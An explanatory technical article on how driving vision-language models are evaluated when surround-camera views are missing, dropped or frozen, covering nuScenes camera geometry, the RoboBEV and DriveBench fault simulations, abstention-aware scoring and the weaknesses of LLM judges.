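# Missing camera views and dropped frames in driving vision-language models

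## Surround cameras and the language models that read them

A driving vision-language model is a neural network that takes camera images and text as input and answers questions about a driving scene, explains it or plans in words. A person can ask it what is behind the car, whether a parked van is likely to pull out, or which manoeuvre would be unsafe. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) gives two main reasons for building such models. Training on internet-scale data may help them on unfamiliar roads or with unfamiliar sensors, and people can question them in plain language, which matters where regulators ask for explanations.

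Many of these models take a surround view as input, usually six synchronized images that together cover the full circle around the car. Sometimes part of this view is missing because a camera sends only black images, keeps sending an old image, or loses frames on the way to the model.

Cameras in ordinary cars sometimes fail. NHTSA's *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display/FMVSS 111* (2025), a recall letter from the US road-safety regulator, covers up to 1,024,407 Toyota, Lexus and Subaru vehicles in which a software error may freeze or blank the rearview image when the car is in reverse. That image goes to a human driver, not a driving model. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) is more relevant to driving software. It raises the concern that Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system fails to detect degraded visibility or to warn the driver in time,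 but the visibility problems came from glare and airborne obscurants rather than failed cameras.

### The nuScenes cameras

Much of the work on driving and language takes its images from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings that *OmniScene* (2025) still treats as a standard benchmark. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with two electric cars, each carrying six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance).

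Each camera takes 12 pictures a second at 1600 by 900 pixels. The front and side cameras have a 70° field of view and point 55° apart, while the rear camera has a 110° field of view. These angles determine how much of the circle around the car each camera covers alone.

| Camera | Points | Field of view | Arc that no other camera covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM_FRONT | straight ahead | 70° | 40° |
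| CAM_FRONT_LEFT | 55° to the left | 70° | 40° |
| CAM_FRONT_RIGHT | 55° to the right | 70° | 40° |
| CAM_BACK_LEFT | 110° to the left | 70° | 35° |
| CAM_BACK_RIGHT | 110° to the right | 70° | 35° |
| CAM_BACK | straight back | 110° | 70° |

The last column is calculated as if the six cameras sat at a single point, so it is somewhat inaccurate close to the bodywork. Still, it gives a fair idea of how much of the view is lost when a camera fails. If CAM_BACK_LEFT fails, half of its view is lost, and the other half still appears at the edges of the two neighbouring images. Losing CAM_BACK leaves the largest gap in coverage.

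The images in a "synchronized" set can be up to about a twentieth of a second apart, because the lidar turns 20 times a second and triggers each camera as the beam sweeps past the middle of that camera's view. Annotators labelled objects only in keyframes, which come twice a second. A car approaching at 10 metres per second gets 5 metres closer between consecutive keyframes but less than a metre closer between consecutive raw camera frames.

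Camera layouts vary between cars. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a dataset recorded by a car with six surround cameras, a long-range camera and a forward-facing stereo pair. Sima and colleagues ran one of their tests on recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company, that contain no rear images. A missing rear view is therefore a fault on some cars but normal on others, and a model trained with rear images won't necessarily cope without them.

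The front image holds most of what matters for following the vehicle ahead. In a lane change, the danger is a vehicle beside the car or coming up fast from behind. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built the video question set MVDriveBench around such situations. In *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, they list three: blind spots to the side and rear in a lane change, the motion of traffic in the adjacent lane in a merge, and crossing traffic at a junction. With the nuScenes cameras, a move to the left depends on CAM_BACK_LEFT for the blind spot, CAM_BACK for faster traffic and CAM_FRONT_LEFT for the gap ahead.

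### How six images reach one model

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into a list of numerical vectors, and the language part of the model processes those vectors together with the words of the question. Developers encode the images from six cameras in roughly three ways, and each way represents a black image differently.

The simplest way to give a language model several camera views is to supply separate images with labels. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, did this for DriveBench, a benchmark that compares answers on clean, damaged and absent images. Their prompt lists up to six images in a fixed order (front, front left, front right, back, back left, back right). A black image keeps its place in that order. The encoder still produces vectors for it, and these encode that the picture is dark, so the model could in principle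 report that a particular camera shows nothing. If the back image is left out instead, a model with only the order to go by could mistake the back left image for the back one.

The words "up to six" in that prompt also matter, because Xie and colleagues supplied only one camera's image when a question concerned only that camera. Blacking out that image leaves the model with no other view, so these questions can test whether it reports that the view is missing but not whether it uses the neighbouring cameras.

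Researchers can also choose whether to blank a camera view before or after the encoder. Xie and colleagues tried both on one driving model, using zero pixels, meaning a black picture that passes through the encoder, and zero features, meaning that they replaced the encoder's output with zeros. A black picture at least resembles a very dark night, but a model may respond quite differently to zeroed features, which don't resemble any photograph.

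A second arrangement joins the views into one picture. Liu and colleagues combine video from six synchronized cameras into a single 30-frame-per-second video, arranged in a grid of two rows and three columns. A dead camera appears as a dark cell, and the cell's position shows which camera failed. A brief dropout may never reach the model, because one frame lasts a thirtieth of a second and video models commonly sample only some of the frames.

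The third way fuses the camera images into a map seen from above, often called a bird's-eye view. The system needs to know each camera's position and direction so that it can place the features it extracts from each image at the matching spot on the ground around the car. *OmniScene* notes that nuScenes supplies this calibration for every frame. If a camera fails, the map still has a region for the missing direction, filled with features computed from a black image and some real information along the edges where neighbouring cameras overlap. Later stages receive one continuous map that doesn't record which camera each region came from. Unless the designers add a signal for camera health, a dead back left camera may therefore look much like an empty road at the back left.

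Sima and colleagues trained a version of UniAD, a bird's-eye-view driving network without a language model, that reads one moment at a time. They moved it from nuScenes to Waymo without further training and dropped the rear cameras from its input. Its average error, the distance between planned and recorded positions, rose from 1.80 to 4.16 metres. The error of a language-based model that had only ever used the front image rose from 2.63 to 2.78 metres. The missing rear views can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, since the roads and the remaining cameras also changed. Even a baseline that just outputs the average nuScenes path for "turn left", "turn right" or "go straight" got worse, from 4.57 to 7.98 metres. Still, the comparison suggests that a network built around one fixed set of cameras can be brittle when the set changes.

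### What DriveLM asks

DriveLM, the source of DriveBench's questions, is both a dataset and a way of organizing questions about driving. The part based on nuScenes has 4,871 frames with about 91 question-answer pairs each. Annotators with driving experience wrote most of the answers using stitched images from all six cameras, so the reference answers assume a complete surround view.

The questions follow the order in which a driver might think. Perception questions cover what is around the car, such as which objects are to its back left or whether a given vehicle is moving. Prediction questions cover what those objects will do next, such as whether one will end up in the car's path. Planning questions concern the car's own options, such as which actions are safe and which could lead to a collision with a particular object. The behaviour question concerns the car's overall course, described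 in words such as "going straight" and "driving slowly". Sima and colleagues derive these descriptions by averaging the car's recorded movement over the next few seconds and sorting it into one of five speed classes and one of five steering classes.

DriveLM links the questions in a graph, and its model, DriveLM-Agent, includes the answers to earlier questions in the text of later ones. If a camera view were missing and the model invented a parked car at the perception stage, that car would still be in the context at the planning and behaviour stages.

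Many questions identify an object with a four-part tag that gives an identifier, a camera name, and the horizontal and vertical position of the object's centre in that camera's image. For example, "c1, CAM_BACK, 827.5, 484.2" refers to an object just right of the middle of the rear image. DriveBench uses the same scheme but scales the coordinates to run from 0 to 1. The tags help testers because they usually identify the evidence view, the image that shows what the question is about. Some questions name two cameras, such as whether a vehicle in the front image will cross the path of a vehicle in the rear image. Others, such as requests for safe actions, name no camera, so the evidence could be in any view.

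The tag also has a drawback. Even after the image has gone black, the model can still read from the tag that an object exists, which side of the car it is on and roughly where it is in the picture. This can help it guess an answer without the image, since something near the middle of the rear image is quite likely to be a car travelling in the same direction.

### Models that answer and models that output a path

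Some models output only text. Those that also output a path or control commands are usually called vision-language-action models. DriveLM-Agent is one of these, although Sima and colleagues call it a vision-language model. It first works through the questions and states a behaviour, then outputs a series of future positions. The researchers divided the coordinate range into 256 bins and gave the model a separate "word" for each, so it generates a path one word at a time, much as it does a sentence.

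When a camera is lost, a model that answers questions can give "cannot tell" as its answer, but a model that outputs a list of positions has no equivalent. The closest it can come is a path that slows down or stays in lane, and that path looks the same whether the model detected the missing view or would have driven that way anyway.

Good answers do not guarantee good paths either. Liu and colleagues tested several specialist models in a driving simulator. Models that gave better answers about surround-view video generally drove more safely, but the researchers set aside Alpamayo-R1-10B as an outlier. They say its path-focused training improved its driving and damaged its question answering.

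A tester also has to check which cameras a model reads. DriveLM-Agent takes a single low-resolution front image, so blacking out CAM_BACK would not change its input, and a stable score on that test would not be evidence of robustness. Sima and colleagues also trained it on the full set of questions, including those about objects in the side and rear cameras, so it learned to give confident answers about things its image could not show.

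### Three responses to a lost view

Suppose a car is in the middle lane of a motorway, its back left camera shows only a black image, and someone asks whether the car can move left.

The model may detect the missing view and reply that the back left image is black and that it cannot tell whether the lane is free. This is an abstention, a reply that the available images are not enough to answer the question. Xie and colleagues quote an abstention in which a model declined to judge an object's motion because of a camera failure, but the question had already mentioned the failure.

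The model may reason from the remaining views. The right edge of the rear image, where a backward-facing camera captures the car's left side, shows the front of a lorry in the left lane, so the model advises against moving there. Overlap between the cameras lets it detect the lorry, but an empty edge would not show that the lane is free, because a car could be in the 35° that only the dead camera covered. If the edge is empty, the model should again abstain.

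The model may instead make up the scene, and reply that the left lane is clear or that a silver car is keeping a safe distance there. This is a fabricated answer, one that describes something the model was never shown. Xie and colleagues asked the largest version of Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, about an object in the rear camera without supplying an image. It answered that the object was in the centre of the picture and seemed to be moving forward, with no visible sign of turning or stopping.

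It is often impossible to tell from the wording of a single answer which of these happened. "Stay in lane, a vehicle is approaching on the left" is as consistent with a guess as with the model having detected the lorry at the edge of the rear image.

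## Simulating a dead camera, a dropped frame or a frozen frame

Datasets such as nuScenes were recorded with working cameras, so testers simulate faults by altering the images before the model receives them. They must choose which fault to simulate, which camera it affects, how many cameras fail, how long the fault lasts and what replaces the missing image. A score is hard to interpret unless all five choices are reported, and published tests sometimes leave one out.

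### Which fault and which camera

A dead camera delivers nothing for the rest of the drive. A dropped frame leaves a short gap before the stream recovers. A frozen camera keeps delivering one old image as if it were current. In the Toyota recall, a single software error could produce both blank and frozen images.

Losing a camera hides only the part of the scene that the neighbouring cameras don't cover. On the nuScenes cars, the front left and front right views begin 20° to either side of straight ahead, so losing the front camera hides 40°. The two rear side views stop 35° short of straight back, so losing the rear camera hides 70°.

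The angle a camera covers is a poor measure of how much its loss matters. Losing the front camera removes 40° of the view, but those 40° usually contain the lane the car is about to drive into. The question also matters. If it is about a van in the rear image, blacking out the rear camera tests what the model does without the view it needs, while blacking out the front left camera tests whether an irrelevant fault changes the answer. If testers pick the camera at random and report only one average, readers can't separate the two effects.

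### How many cameras, and for how long

DriveBench's two missing-image faults, Camera Crash and Frame Lost, come from an older benchmark for networks that don't process language. In *RoboBEV*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) applied eight kinds of image damage to the nuScenes validation set. They ran 26 bird's-eye-view detectors, which locate vehicles, pedestrians and other objects around the car, on the damaged images. Several of these researchers later built DriveBench.

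In RoboBEV both faults depend on a severity number, which is 2 at the easy level, 4 at the moderate level and 5 at the hard level. For Camera Crash, the severity is the number of cameras that fail. The researchers pick that many at random, and the same cameras stay dead from frame to frame. For Frame Lost, every camera has its own chance of dropping out at every input frame:

probability of a drop = severity / 6

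Both rules therefore remove two, four or five images on average, but under Frame Lost the number varies from frame to frame. At the easy level, no images are missing in about 9% of frames, and exactly two are missing in about 33%. At the hard level, all six are missing in about a third of frames, whereas Camera Crash always leaves one camera working.

The easy level of RoboBEV's Camera Crash already removes two cameras, so RoboBEV has no setting for a single dead camera, which is probably the most likely failure on a real car. When two or more cameras are dead, the gap is also larger if they are neighbours, because the strip they both covered is lost too. The table applies the nuScenes angles to one dead camera and to the three levels of Camera Crash.

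| Dead cameras | Smallest possible gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35° (back left or back right) | 70° (rear) |
| 2 | 70° (back left and back right) | 125° (rear and one rear side camera) |
| 4 | 180° (rear and a camera not next to it still work) | 235° (two neighbours other than the rear camera still work) |
| 5 | 250° (only the rear camera works) | 290° (only one of the other five works) |

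The hidden field of view can differ by 55° between two runs at the same severity, so a tester should report which cameras are dead as well as how many.

This may explain an odd result in RoboBEV. In the results table in Xie, Kong and colleagues' code repository, every detector tested on both faults scores lower under Frame Lost than under Camera Crash. DETR3D, which looks at one moment at a time, falls from 0.422 on clean images to 0.286 under Camera Crash and 0.260 under Frame Lost. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them.) The gap between the two faults is puzzling because both remove the same number of images on average, and a detector without memory can't tell a long fault from a short one. Perhaps the fixed set of dead cameras happened to spare views with many objects, but that is a guess.

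How long a camera's images are missing matters for detectors that use earlier frames. Xie and colleagues designed Frame Lost to test whether a detector can fall back on the last image from the same camera. In one of their examples, the front left image is missing under both Frame Lost and Camera Crash. BEVFormer, a detector that carries a memory of past frames, still attempts predictions for that area under Frame Lost but outputs none under Camera Crash. At the hard level of Frame Lost, the previous image from the same camera is also missing five times out of six, so a detector usually can't fall back on it.

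A longer memory does not reliably help either. Xie and colleagues compared three versions of the SOLOFusion detector by resilience rate, which is the average score over the three severities divided by the clean score. Under Frame Lost, the short-memory version kept 56% of its clean score, the long-memory version kept 51%, and the version combining both kept 64%. Under Camera Crash, the figures were 65%, 65% and 71%.

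For a model with memory, a tester therefore has to report how long the fault had lasted when the question was asked. The tester should also report the frame rate, because one lost frame in a test that uses only nuScenes keyframes is a gap of half a second, or about six consecutive raw camera frames.

Other sensors can almost entirely make up for lost camera data. BEVFusion is a detector that can combine cameras with lidar. Under Camera Crash, its score fell from 0.412 to 0.278 when it had only cameras, but from 0.714 to 0.696 when it also had lidar. A driving vision-language model that reads only camera images has no other sensor to rely on. A follow-up paper, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), extends the tests of camera-lidar detectors to the complete failure of a sensor.

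### What replaces the missing image

RoboBEV uses the word "drop" to describe what its faults do to images. Software usually still expects something in the image's place, and the choice of replacement determines how much the model can learn about the fault.

| Replacement | What reaches the model | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Black picture | A uniformly dark image in the usual position | This camera shows nothing |
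| No picture | Fewer images than usual | The set is short; labels on the others are needed to tell which one is missing |
| Random noise | An image of static | The signal is broken, if the model recognizes static |
| Zeroed features | Zeros in place of the image encoder's output | Unclear, because no photograph produces this input |
| Last good frame | A normal picture that is out of date | Nothing, unless the model compares it with other images |

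A picture made of zeros makes the fault obvious, and it has no noise, unlike a real night scene. For Dark, the night setting in DriveBench, Xie and colleagues lower the brightness and then add noise to imitate a sensor in poor light. A model that reports a dead camera when it gets a perfectly black picture may still mistake the view from a capped lens, which has faint sensor noise, for a dark street.

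Many image encoders first subtract an average colour from every picture. If a tester sets the pixel values to zero after that step, the result is a plain greyish picture instead of a black one, and the model may respond to it differently.

Leaving the image out is the natural way to simulate a car that never had that camera. It is less suitable for simulating a failure, because a real system may well keep the camera's slot in the input and fill it with something. Random noise simulates a damaged cable better than a dead camera. DriveBench includes a similar but separate fault, Bit Error, which scrambles only some of the image data.

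Zeroing the features is a convenient way to remove all visual information, but it can give a very different result from using black pixels. Xie and colleagues compared the two on the driving model DriveLM-Agent, which they had fine-tuned on the original DriveLM data. On multiple-choice questions about how an object is moving, the model scored 95.6% with the real images, 64.9% with black images and 90.7% with zeroed features.

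Most objects in that data are going straight ahead, so a model can score high without features by defaulting to the most common answer. Zeroed features apparently left this default intact, while black images disrupted it. On questions about the car's own behaviour, where the most common answer is less likely to be right, the scores were 58.8% with real images, 28.2% with black images and 35.9% with zeroed features. A paper that reports a "no image" result therefore needs to say which of the two methods it used.

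### How DriveBench applies these faults

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench from 200 keyframes in the training part of DriveLM. They chose frames to balance the answers, since "going ahead" would otherwise dominate, and left out cases that were too hard even for people. They say in their preprint that they also favoured cases GPT-4o could interpret correctly. This gives some assurance that the clean images hold enough evidence, but it could favour GPT-4o, which is one of the models tested. DriveLM-Agent may also have an advantage, because it may have been trained on some of these frames.

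The 200 keyframes come with 1,261 questions: 400 on perception, 61 on prediction, 600 on planning and 200 on behaviour. One passage in the preprint has a total of 1,461, which is 200 higher, and has four planning questions per keyframe instead of the three in the table. The later supplement to the conference paper corrects the total to 1,261 but still has "four" in the text, so the table is more reliable.

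Xie and colleagues ran 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, in 17 settings. The models are GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two driving specialists, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins. The settings are clean images, 15 kinds of image damage and a text-only baseline in which every image is black. The paper's count of 19,200 images is six cameras times 200 keyframes times 16 versions (one clean and 15 damaged).

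Its other headline number, 20,498 question-answer pairs, includes a second set of questions that GPT-4 adapted to mention or ask about the damage. The paper gives the size of this set as 19,237, but the parts it lists add up to 19,273, so two digits were probably swapped.

Only two of the 15 kinds of damage remove whole images. The rest are weather, dirt on the lens, blur, oversaturated colours and transmission errors. The main results table reports damaged images as an average over all 15, which is a poor measure of the effect of missing cameras.

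The supplement by Xie and colleagues defines Camera Crash as replacing the affected frames with black ones, to represent "a complete loss of data for specific viewpoints or cameras". Frame Lost sets randomly chosen frames to black, to imitate partial corruption or a brief transmission failure. The researchers credit earlier work, including RoboBEV, for the image-processing methods, but the definitions don't include the number of cameras that fail or which of RoboBEV's severities applies. The number must exist somewhere, because the second set includes questions about how many cameras have failed. To repeat the test, it would be safer to count the black images in the published data than to assume that two, four or five cameras fail, as in RoboBEV.

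A dead camera and a dropped frame differ much less in DriveBench than in RoboBEV. By default, DriveBench gives the model only a single moment, in which both faults appear as a black image. The only remaining difference is how the images to black out are chosen.

Xie and colleagues ran one small experiment that also gave Qwen2-VL 7B the two previous keyframes, about one second of history. They tested it only with all images clean and with all images black. Generating 15 kinds of damage for every earlier frame would have taken too many resources, so they left that to future work. DriveBench therefore has no result for a camera that worked a moment ago and has now failed, the case where earlier frames should help most.

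The most serious limitation is that, for questions about one object, Xie and colleagues give the model only the image from the camera that shows the object. If that image goes black, the model has no visual evidence, and its input is the same as in the text-only baseline. If a different camera fails, the model never receives the black image, so its input is the same as in the clean version.

A score on these questions is thus a mixture:

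score under the fault = (1 − q) × clean score + q × text-only score

Here q is the share of questions whose only image went black. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right with images and 30% without. It will score about 50% if q is one third and about 35% if q is five sixths, even though it behaves the same way in both cases. Without q, a reader can't tell whether a high score means that the model copes well with missing images or that few images were blacked out.

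The reader also cannot easily recover q from the results. Qwen2-VL 7B scored 59.0% on clean images, 58.0% under Camera Crash, 56.0% under Frame Lost and 56.5% with text only. With 200 questions, these gaps could be due to chance. To find out how a model uses neighbouring views, a tester would have to supply all six images for every question and deliberately black out the one that contains the evidence.

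### Freezing a camera

Neither RoboBEV's eight faults nor DriveBench's fifteen include a frozen or delayed image. This omission matters because a frozen image gives the model a sharp, well-lit and believable picture of a scene that has since changed.

At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so an image that is half a second old is out of date by about 7 metres, and one that is two seconds old by about 28 metres. If a pedestrian was standing 35 metres ahead when the front camera froze, the car is about 7 metres away two seconds later, but the image still shows the pedestrian 35 metres ahead. For traffic moving in the same direction, the error depends on the difference in speed. A car that was 30 metres behind and closing at 10 metres a second will be 10 metres behind after two seconds.

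The model can detect the freeze only by comparing images. If it receives several frames from each camera, the frozen camera's frames are identical while the others change. If it receives only one frame from each of the six cameras, it has to compare the areas where neighbouring views overlap, which are 15° wide between most cameras and 20° wide beside the rear camera. An object in an overlap should appear in both images, but a freeze can leave it in only one or show it in inconsistent positions. Both clues are much weaker while the car waits at a red light.

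For a question about one object, DriveBench usually gives the model a single image from one camera, so the model has nothing to compare a frozen frame with. Even a perfect model would answer from the old image, and a wrong answer would reflect only the image's age. A fair test has to supply recent frames, the other views or a time stamp.

A constant delay is even harder to notice than a frozen frame. Each image differs from the one before, so a check for repeated images won't detect it. But with a half-second delay at 50 km/h, the car is still about 7 metres past the point where the image was taken.

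Testers can simulate a frozen or delayed camera with nuScenes, which includes the raw images between labelled keyframes. To freeze a camera, they repeat one image in place of all its later ones. To delay it, they shift its whole image sequence. Half-second steps are the most practical because they match the interval between keyframes, so testers can compare the labels for the old image with those for the current one.

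DriveLM's object tags may not match the image in a frozen-frame test, because each tag gives an object's position in the current image. The frozen image may show empty road or a different car there. The tester can describe the object in words instead, or keep the tag and treat the mismatch as another clue to the fault.

Many questions have the same answer before and after a camera freezes. A van that was parked two seconds ago is probably still parked, so a model that answers from the frozen frame will probably be right. Only questions whose correct answer has changed since the freeze can reveal that the model is relying on an old frame, such as whether the lane to the left is free when a motorcycle has since entered it.

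## Choosing the questions and scoring the answers

A dead or frozen camera matters only for questions whose evidence it would have shown. The model should answer every other question as if the camera were working. A tester therefore has to work out where the evidence for each question is before deciding what counts as a good answer.

### Where the evidence lies

If a car's rear camera fails, the evidence needed to answer a question may be in a working camera's view, partly recoverable from an overlapping view or an earlier frame, or available only in the lost view.

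| Evidence | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Still visible | Is the pedestrian in the front image crossing the road? | The usual answer |
| Partly recoverable | Is there a lorry just behind the car in the lane to the left? | As much as the remaining images support, or an abstention if that is too little |
| Only in the lost view | Is the vehicle directly behind turning? | An abstention that names the missing view |

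DriveLM's object tags allow a quick first sort, but an object near the edge of one image often appears in the next image too. The nuScenes labels give each object's position in three dimensions, so a tester can calculate where it would appear in all six images. Yu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, use these labels to draw three-dimensional boxes on camera images. If an object's box falls only in the missing image, the evidence is lost. If part of the box falls in a neighbouring image, the tester should check that image, because another vehicle may be hiding the object there.

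Whether an earlier frame helps depends on the question. A rear image from half a second ago is enough to tell whether the vehicle behind is a bus, but not whether it has just begun to turn.

In doubtful cases, the tester can show several people the same input the model will receive. If they agree on an answer, it becomes the reference answer. If they can't tell, the question belongs with those whose evidence is lost. Xie and colleagues had people answer DriveBench's questions about how an object is moving, using samples of 15 keyframes. Their accuracy was 93% on clean images, 80% under Camera Crash and 40% under Frame Lost. These figures are rough because a single answer changes accuracy by almost 7 points, but Frame Lost seems to have removed far more of the evidence than Camera Crash.

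The models' scores support the same conclusion. If a model does much worse without images, the mixture formula for single-camera questions gives an estimate of q, the share of these questions whose only image went black. Phi-3 and the largest Qwen2-VL lose the most accuracy on these questions when every image is black, and the estimates from their scores are both about 84% under Frame Lost and just under 60% under Camera Crash. Other models' scores give quite different values, and LLaVA-NeXT scores lower under either fault than with no image, which could not happen if the formula held. Labeling each question is much safer than estimating q from the scores.

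Some questions depend on several cameras at once. In one DriveBench scene, the important objects include a yellow truck in front, a white truck to the front right, and a black pickup and a black SUV behind. If the rear camera fails, a good answer lists the yellow and white trucks and says that the area behind is unknown. The tester should score each object separately, because a single score for the whole answer would not show which objects the model handled correctly.

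Planning questions need a different kind of reference answer, because a car has to do something even when it lacks information. If someone asks whether the car can change lanes and the relevant view is missing, "cannot tell" is correct but incomplete. The best answer adds a cautious action, such as staying in lane until the view returns.

To test how much the coordinates in an object tag help the 7B version of Qwen2-VL guess, Xie and colleagues replaced them with a red box drawn on the image. This lowered accuracy by 3 points with clean images and by 6.5 points, to 50%, with black images, which removed the box as well. That is a small difference for 200 questions, but it fits the idea that the model was guessing from the coordinates.

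### Why "cannot tell" has to be an option

DriveBench's multiple-choice questions about an object's motion offer three options, such as "going ahead", "turn left" and "turn right", and its questions about the car's own behaviour offer four. Random guessing therefore scores about 33% on the first type and 25% on the second, while declining to answer scores zero, even when the image is missing and none of the options is justified.

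Scoring abstentions as errors can make a safer model look worse. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, accuracy fell for many models, partly because some abstained and those abstentions counted as errors.

It also makes low scores hard to interpret. The largest Qwen2-VL falls from 60% on clean images to 23.5% on black ones, which is below chance. It may have declined to answer many of the questions, or it may have picked "turn left" repeatedly. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, although a model that declined to answer would be much more trustworthy.

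Every question has to include an option such as "cannot tell from the available images", even when all cameras are working, because otherwise the option's presence would reveal the fault. Its position in the list should vary too. The tester also has to exclude questions that people can't answer even from the full set of images, since abstaining on those would be reasonable. Xie and colleagues left out, for example, cases involving turning cars whose motion is hard to judge from a single image and objects hidden behind others.

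### Four rates

A test with a lost camera view needs at least four numbers. In the formulas below, a question is unaffected if its evidence is still visible, and affected if its evidence was only in the lost view.

accuracy retained = correct answers to unaffected questions during the fault / correct answers to the same questions with all images intact

abstention rate = abstentions on affected questions / number of affected questions

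fabrication rate = fabricated answers to affected questions / number of affected questions

false alarm rate = abstentions or reports of a missing view with all images intact / number of questions asked with all images intact

The fabrication rate includes lucky guesses. If a model says the unseen car behind is going straight, and it is, the model has still described something it was not shown. On multiple-choice questions, the abstention and fabrication rates add up to 100%, as long as the model always picks one of the options.

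Free-text answers are harder to classify. "Keep a safe distance" neither abstains nor describes anything unseen, so it needs its own category. An answer can also both abstain and describe something unseen, for example by reporting that the rear image is black and then saying that the car behind is keeping its distance. It is best to count such an answer as fabricated, since a driver or a planning system could act on the invented part.

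Each rate can reveal a failure that the others miss. A model that always abstains has a perfect abstention rate, but it retains no accuracy and has a 100% false alarm rate. Partly recoverable questions should stay out of all four rates. For these, the tester can report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

### An invented example

Suppose a test has 200 multiple-choice questions, 60 of which depend on a missing rear camera view. Two hypothetical models, P and Q, each answer all 140 unaffected questions and get 84 right. On the 60 affected questions, P always guesses and is right half the time, while Q mostly abstains.

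| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected questions: right / wrong | 84 / 56 | 84 / 56 |
| Affected questions: right / wrong / abstained | 30 / 30 / 0 | 5 / 5 / 50 |
| Accuracy on all 200 | 57% | 44.5% |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 83% |
| Fabrication rate | 100% | 17% |

P has much higher accuracy, although the models are equally good at everything they can see. P's entire lead comes from 25 extra lucky guesses, and it also gave 25 extra wrong answers about a part of the road it could not see.

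One way to take this into account is to give one point for a right answer, none for an abstention and minus c points for a wrong answer:

score = right answers − c × wrong answers

P's score is 114 − 86c and Q's is 89 − 61c. They tie at 28 points when c is 1. Q scores higher when c is above 1, meaning that a wrong answer loses more points than a right one gains. For example, if c is 2, P scores −58 and Q scores −33.

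Both of those scores are negative, so a model that abstained on all 200 questions would score zero and beat both. A single penalized score can therefore rank a useless model first. Applying the penalty only to the affected questions avoids this, because always abstaining is the best behavior on those questions. With c at 2, P would score −30 on them and Q would score −5.

Under the same rule, a guess with probability p of being right gains points on average if p is greater than c / (1 + c). P's guesses are right half the time, so they gain points on average only if c is less than 1. If a guess is right 80% of the time, it gains points on average as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than four times the reward for a right one.

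The table leaves out two of the four rates because they require a second run with all six images. If both models get the same 84 questions right in that run, accuracy retained is 100% for both. If Q also abstains on 50 of the other 60 questions in that run, the dead camera isn't causing it to abstain.

The scoring rule also affects how people build their systems. Yu and colleagues took fourth place in a 2025 competition on driving questions with a system whose instructions include "No hedging (avoid: maybe, likely, seems)". That instruction makes sense if abstentions earn no points, but in a car with a failed camera it pushes the model to fabricate answers.

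The 96% accuracy that Yu and colleagues report under severe image damage is weak evidence that their model coped with the damage, because their system also receives an undamaged text list of the labelled objects. The list gives each object's type and distance, and often whether it is moving. To test the loss of a camera's view, a tester would have to remove from the list every object that only that camera could have shown.

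### When one answer is usually right

Guessing works best when most questions have the same answer. Xie and colleagues found that about 78.6% of DriveLM's multiple-choice behaviour answers are "Going Straight", and estimated that always choosing it would score over 70%, so they resampled the data for DriveBench.

Their estimate seems to consider steering alone. With speed included, the most common answer in the training data, going straight and not moving, makes up only about 22% of the answers. How well the guess works in practice depends on how many wrong options also include "going straight".

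Resampling reduced the problem but did not remove it. According to the counts in the supplement, "Going Straight" still accounts for about 56% of DriveBench's behaviour answers, and "Going Ahead" for half of the answers about how an object is moving. Xie and colleagues deliberately kept these answers the most common because these movements are the most common on real roads.

On questions about an object's motion, both versions of LLaVA-1.5 score exactly 50% on clean images, on black images and under all 15 kinds of damage. Xie and colleagues found that the model always chooses "Going Ahead". It would retain 100% of its accuracy no matter which camera failed, so it would look like the most robust model in the test.

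On clean images, the best model answers only 60% of these questions correctly, while LLaVA-1.5 gets 50% by giving the same answer every time. With 200 questions, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about 7 points either way. Scores therefore have little room to fall measurably when an image is lost, so a small drop is weak evidence of robustness.

Other driving datasets have similar problems. In BDD-X, which pairs driving videos with descriptions and explanations, most of the car's actions are stopping or going ahead. Xie and colleagues also ran four models on BDD-OIA, where the task is to predict the car's action. Without images, three of them got exactly the same score, 15.44, which suggests they all defaulted to the same answer.

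A tester can reduce the effect by averaging the accuracy for each possible answer:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy when the answer is "ahead" + accuracy when it is "left" + accuracy when it is "right") / 3

A model that always says "ahead" gets 33% balanced accuracy, however common that answer is. The tester should also report ordinary accuracy, next to the scores of the best constant answer and the text-only baseline. Balanced accuracy better measures whether a model uses the image, but ordinary accuracy on a realistic mix of questions is closer to how often the model would be right on the road.

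### When a language model grades the answers

Free-text answers have no option letter to check, so many testers use an LLM judge. An older method measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, but this mostly rewards matching the reference's style. On DriveBench's planning questions with clean images, DriveLM-Agent scores 53 out of 100 on one such measure, ROUGE-L, while GPT-4o scores 6.5. DriveLM-Agent was trained on answers written in the same template as the references, and it still scores 47 with no images.

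DriveBench uses GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, as its judge. The judge receives a scoring rubric, the reference answer and the tested model's answer. For some tasks it also receives the question and a short description of the object. It does not see the images, and the published prompts do not indicate which images the tested model received.

Xie and colleagues had the judge grade an answer that the largest Qwen2-VL made up, without the image, about an object in the rear camera. It got 75 out of 100, with the same marks in every category as the model's answer with the image. Both answers got 10 of the 15 points for awareness of environmental conditions, although neither mentions any. The answer made with the image wrongly puts the car in the lane ahead, but it scored no lower than the guess.

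This rubric also penalizes abstention. It gives 50 points for choosing the correct option and none of those points for any other choice, "regardless of explanation quality". A model that correctly explains that the view is missing can therefore get at most 50 points, 25 fewer than the guess got.

In another example, the same model had to suggest an action based on a motorcycle in the back left image. The reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. With the image, the model mistook the motorcycle for a stop sign and recommended stopping, and the judge gave it 43 points. Without the image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary and recommended slowing down or stopping. The judge gave this answer 77 points, including 30 of the 40 for the right action, although both answers contradict the reference.

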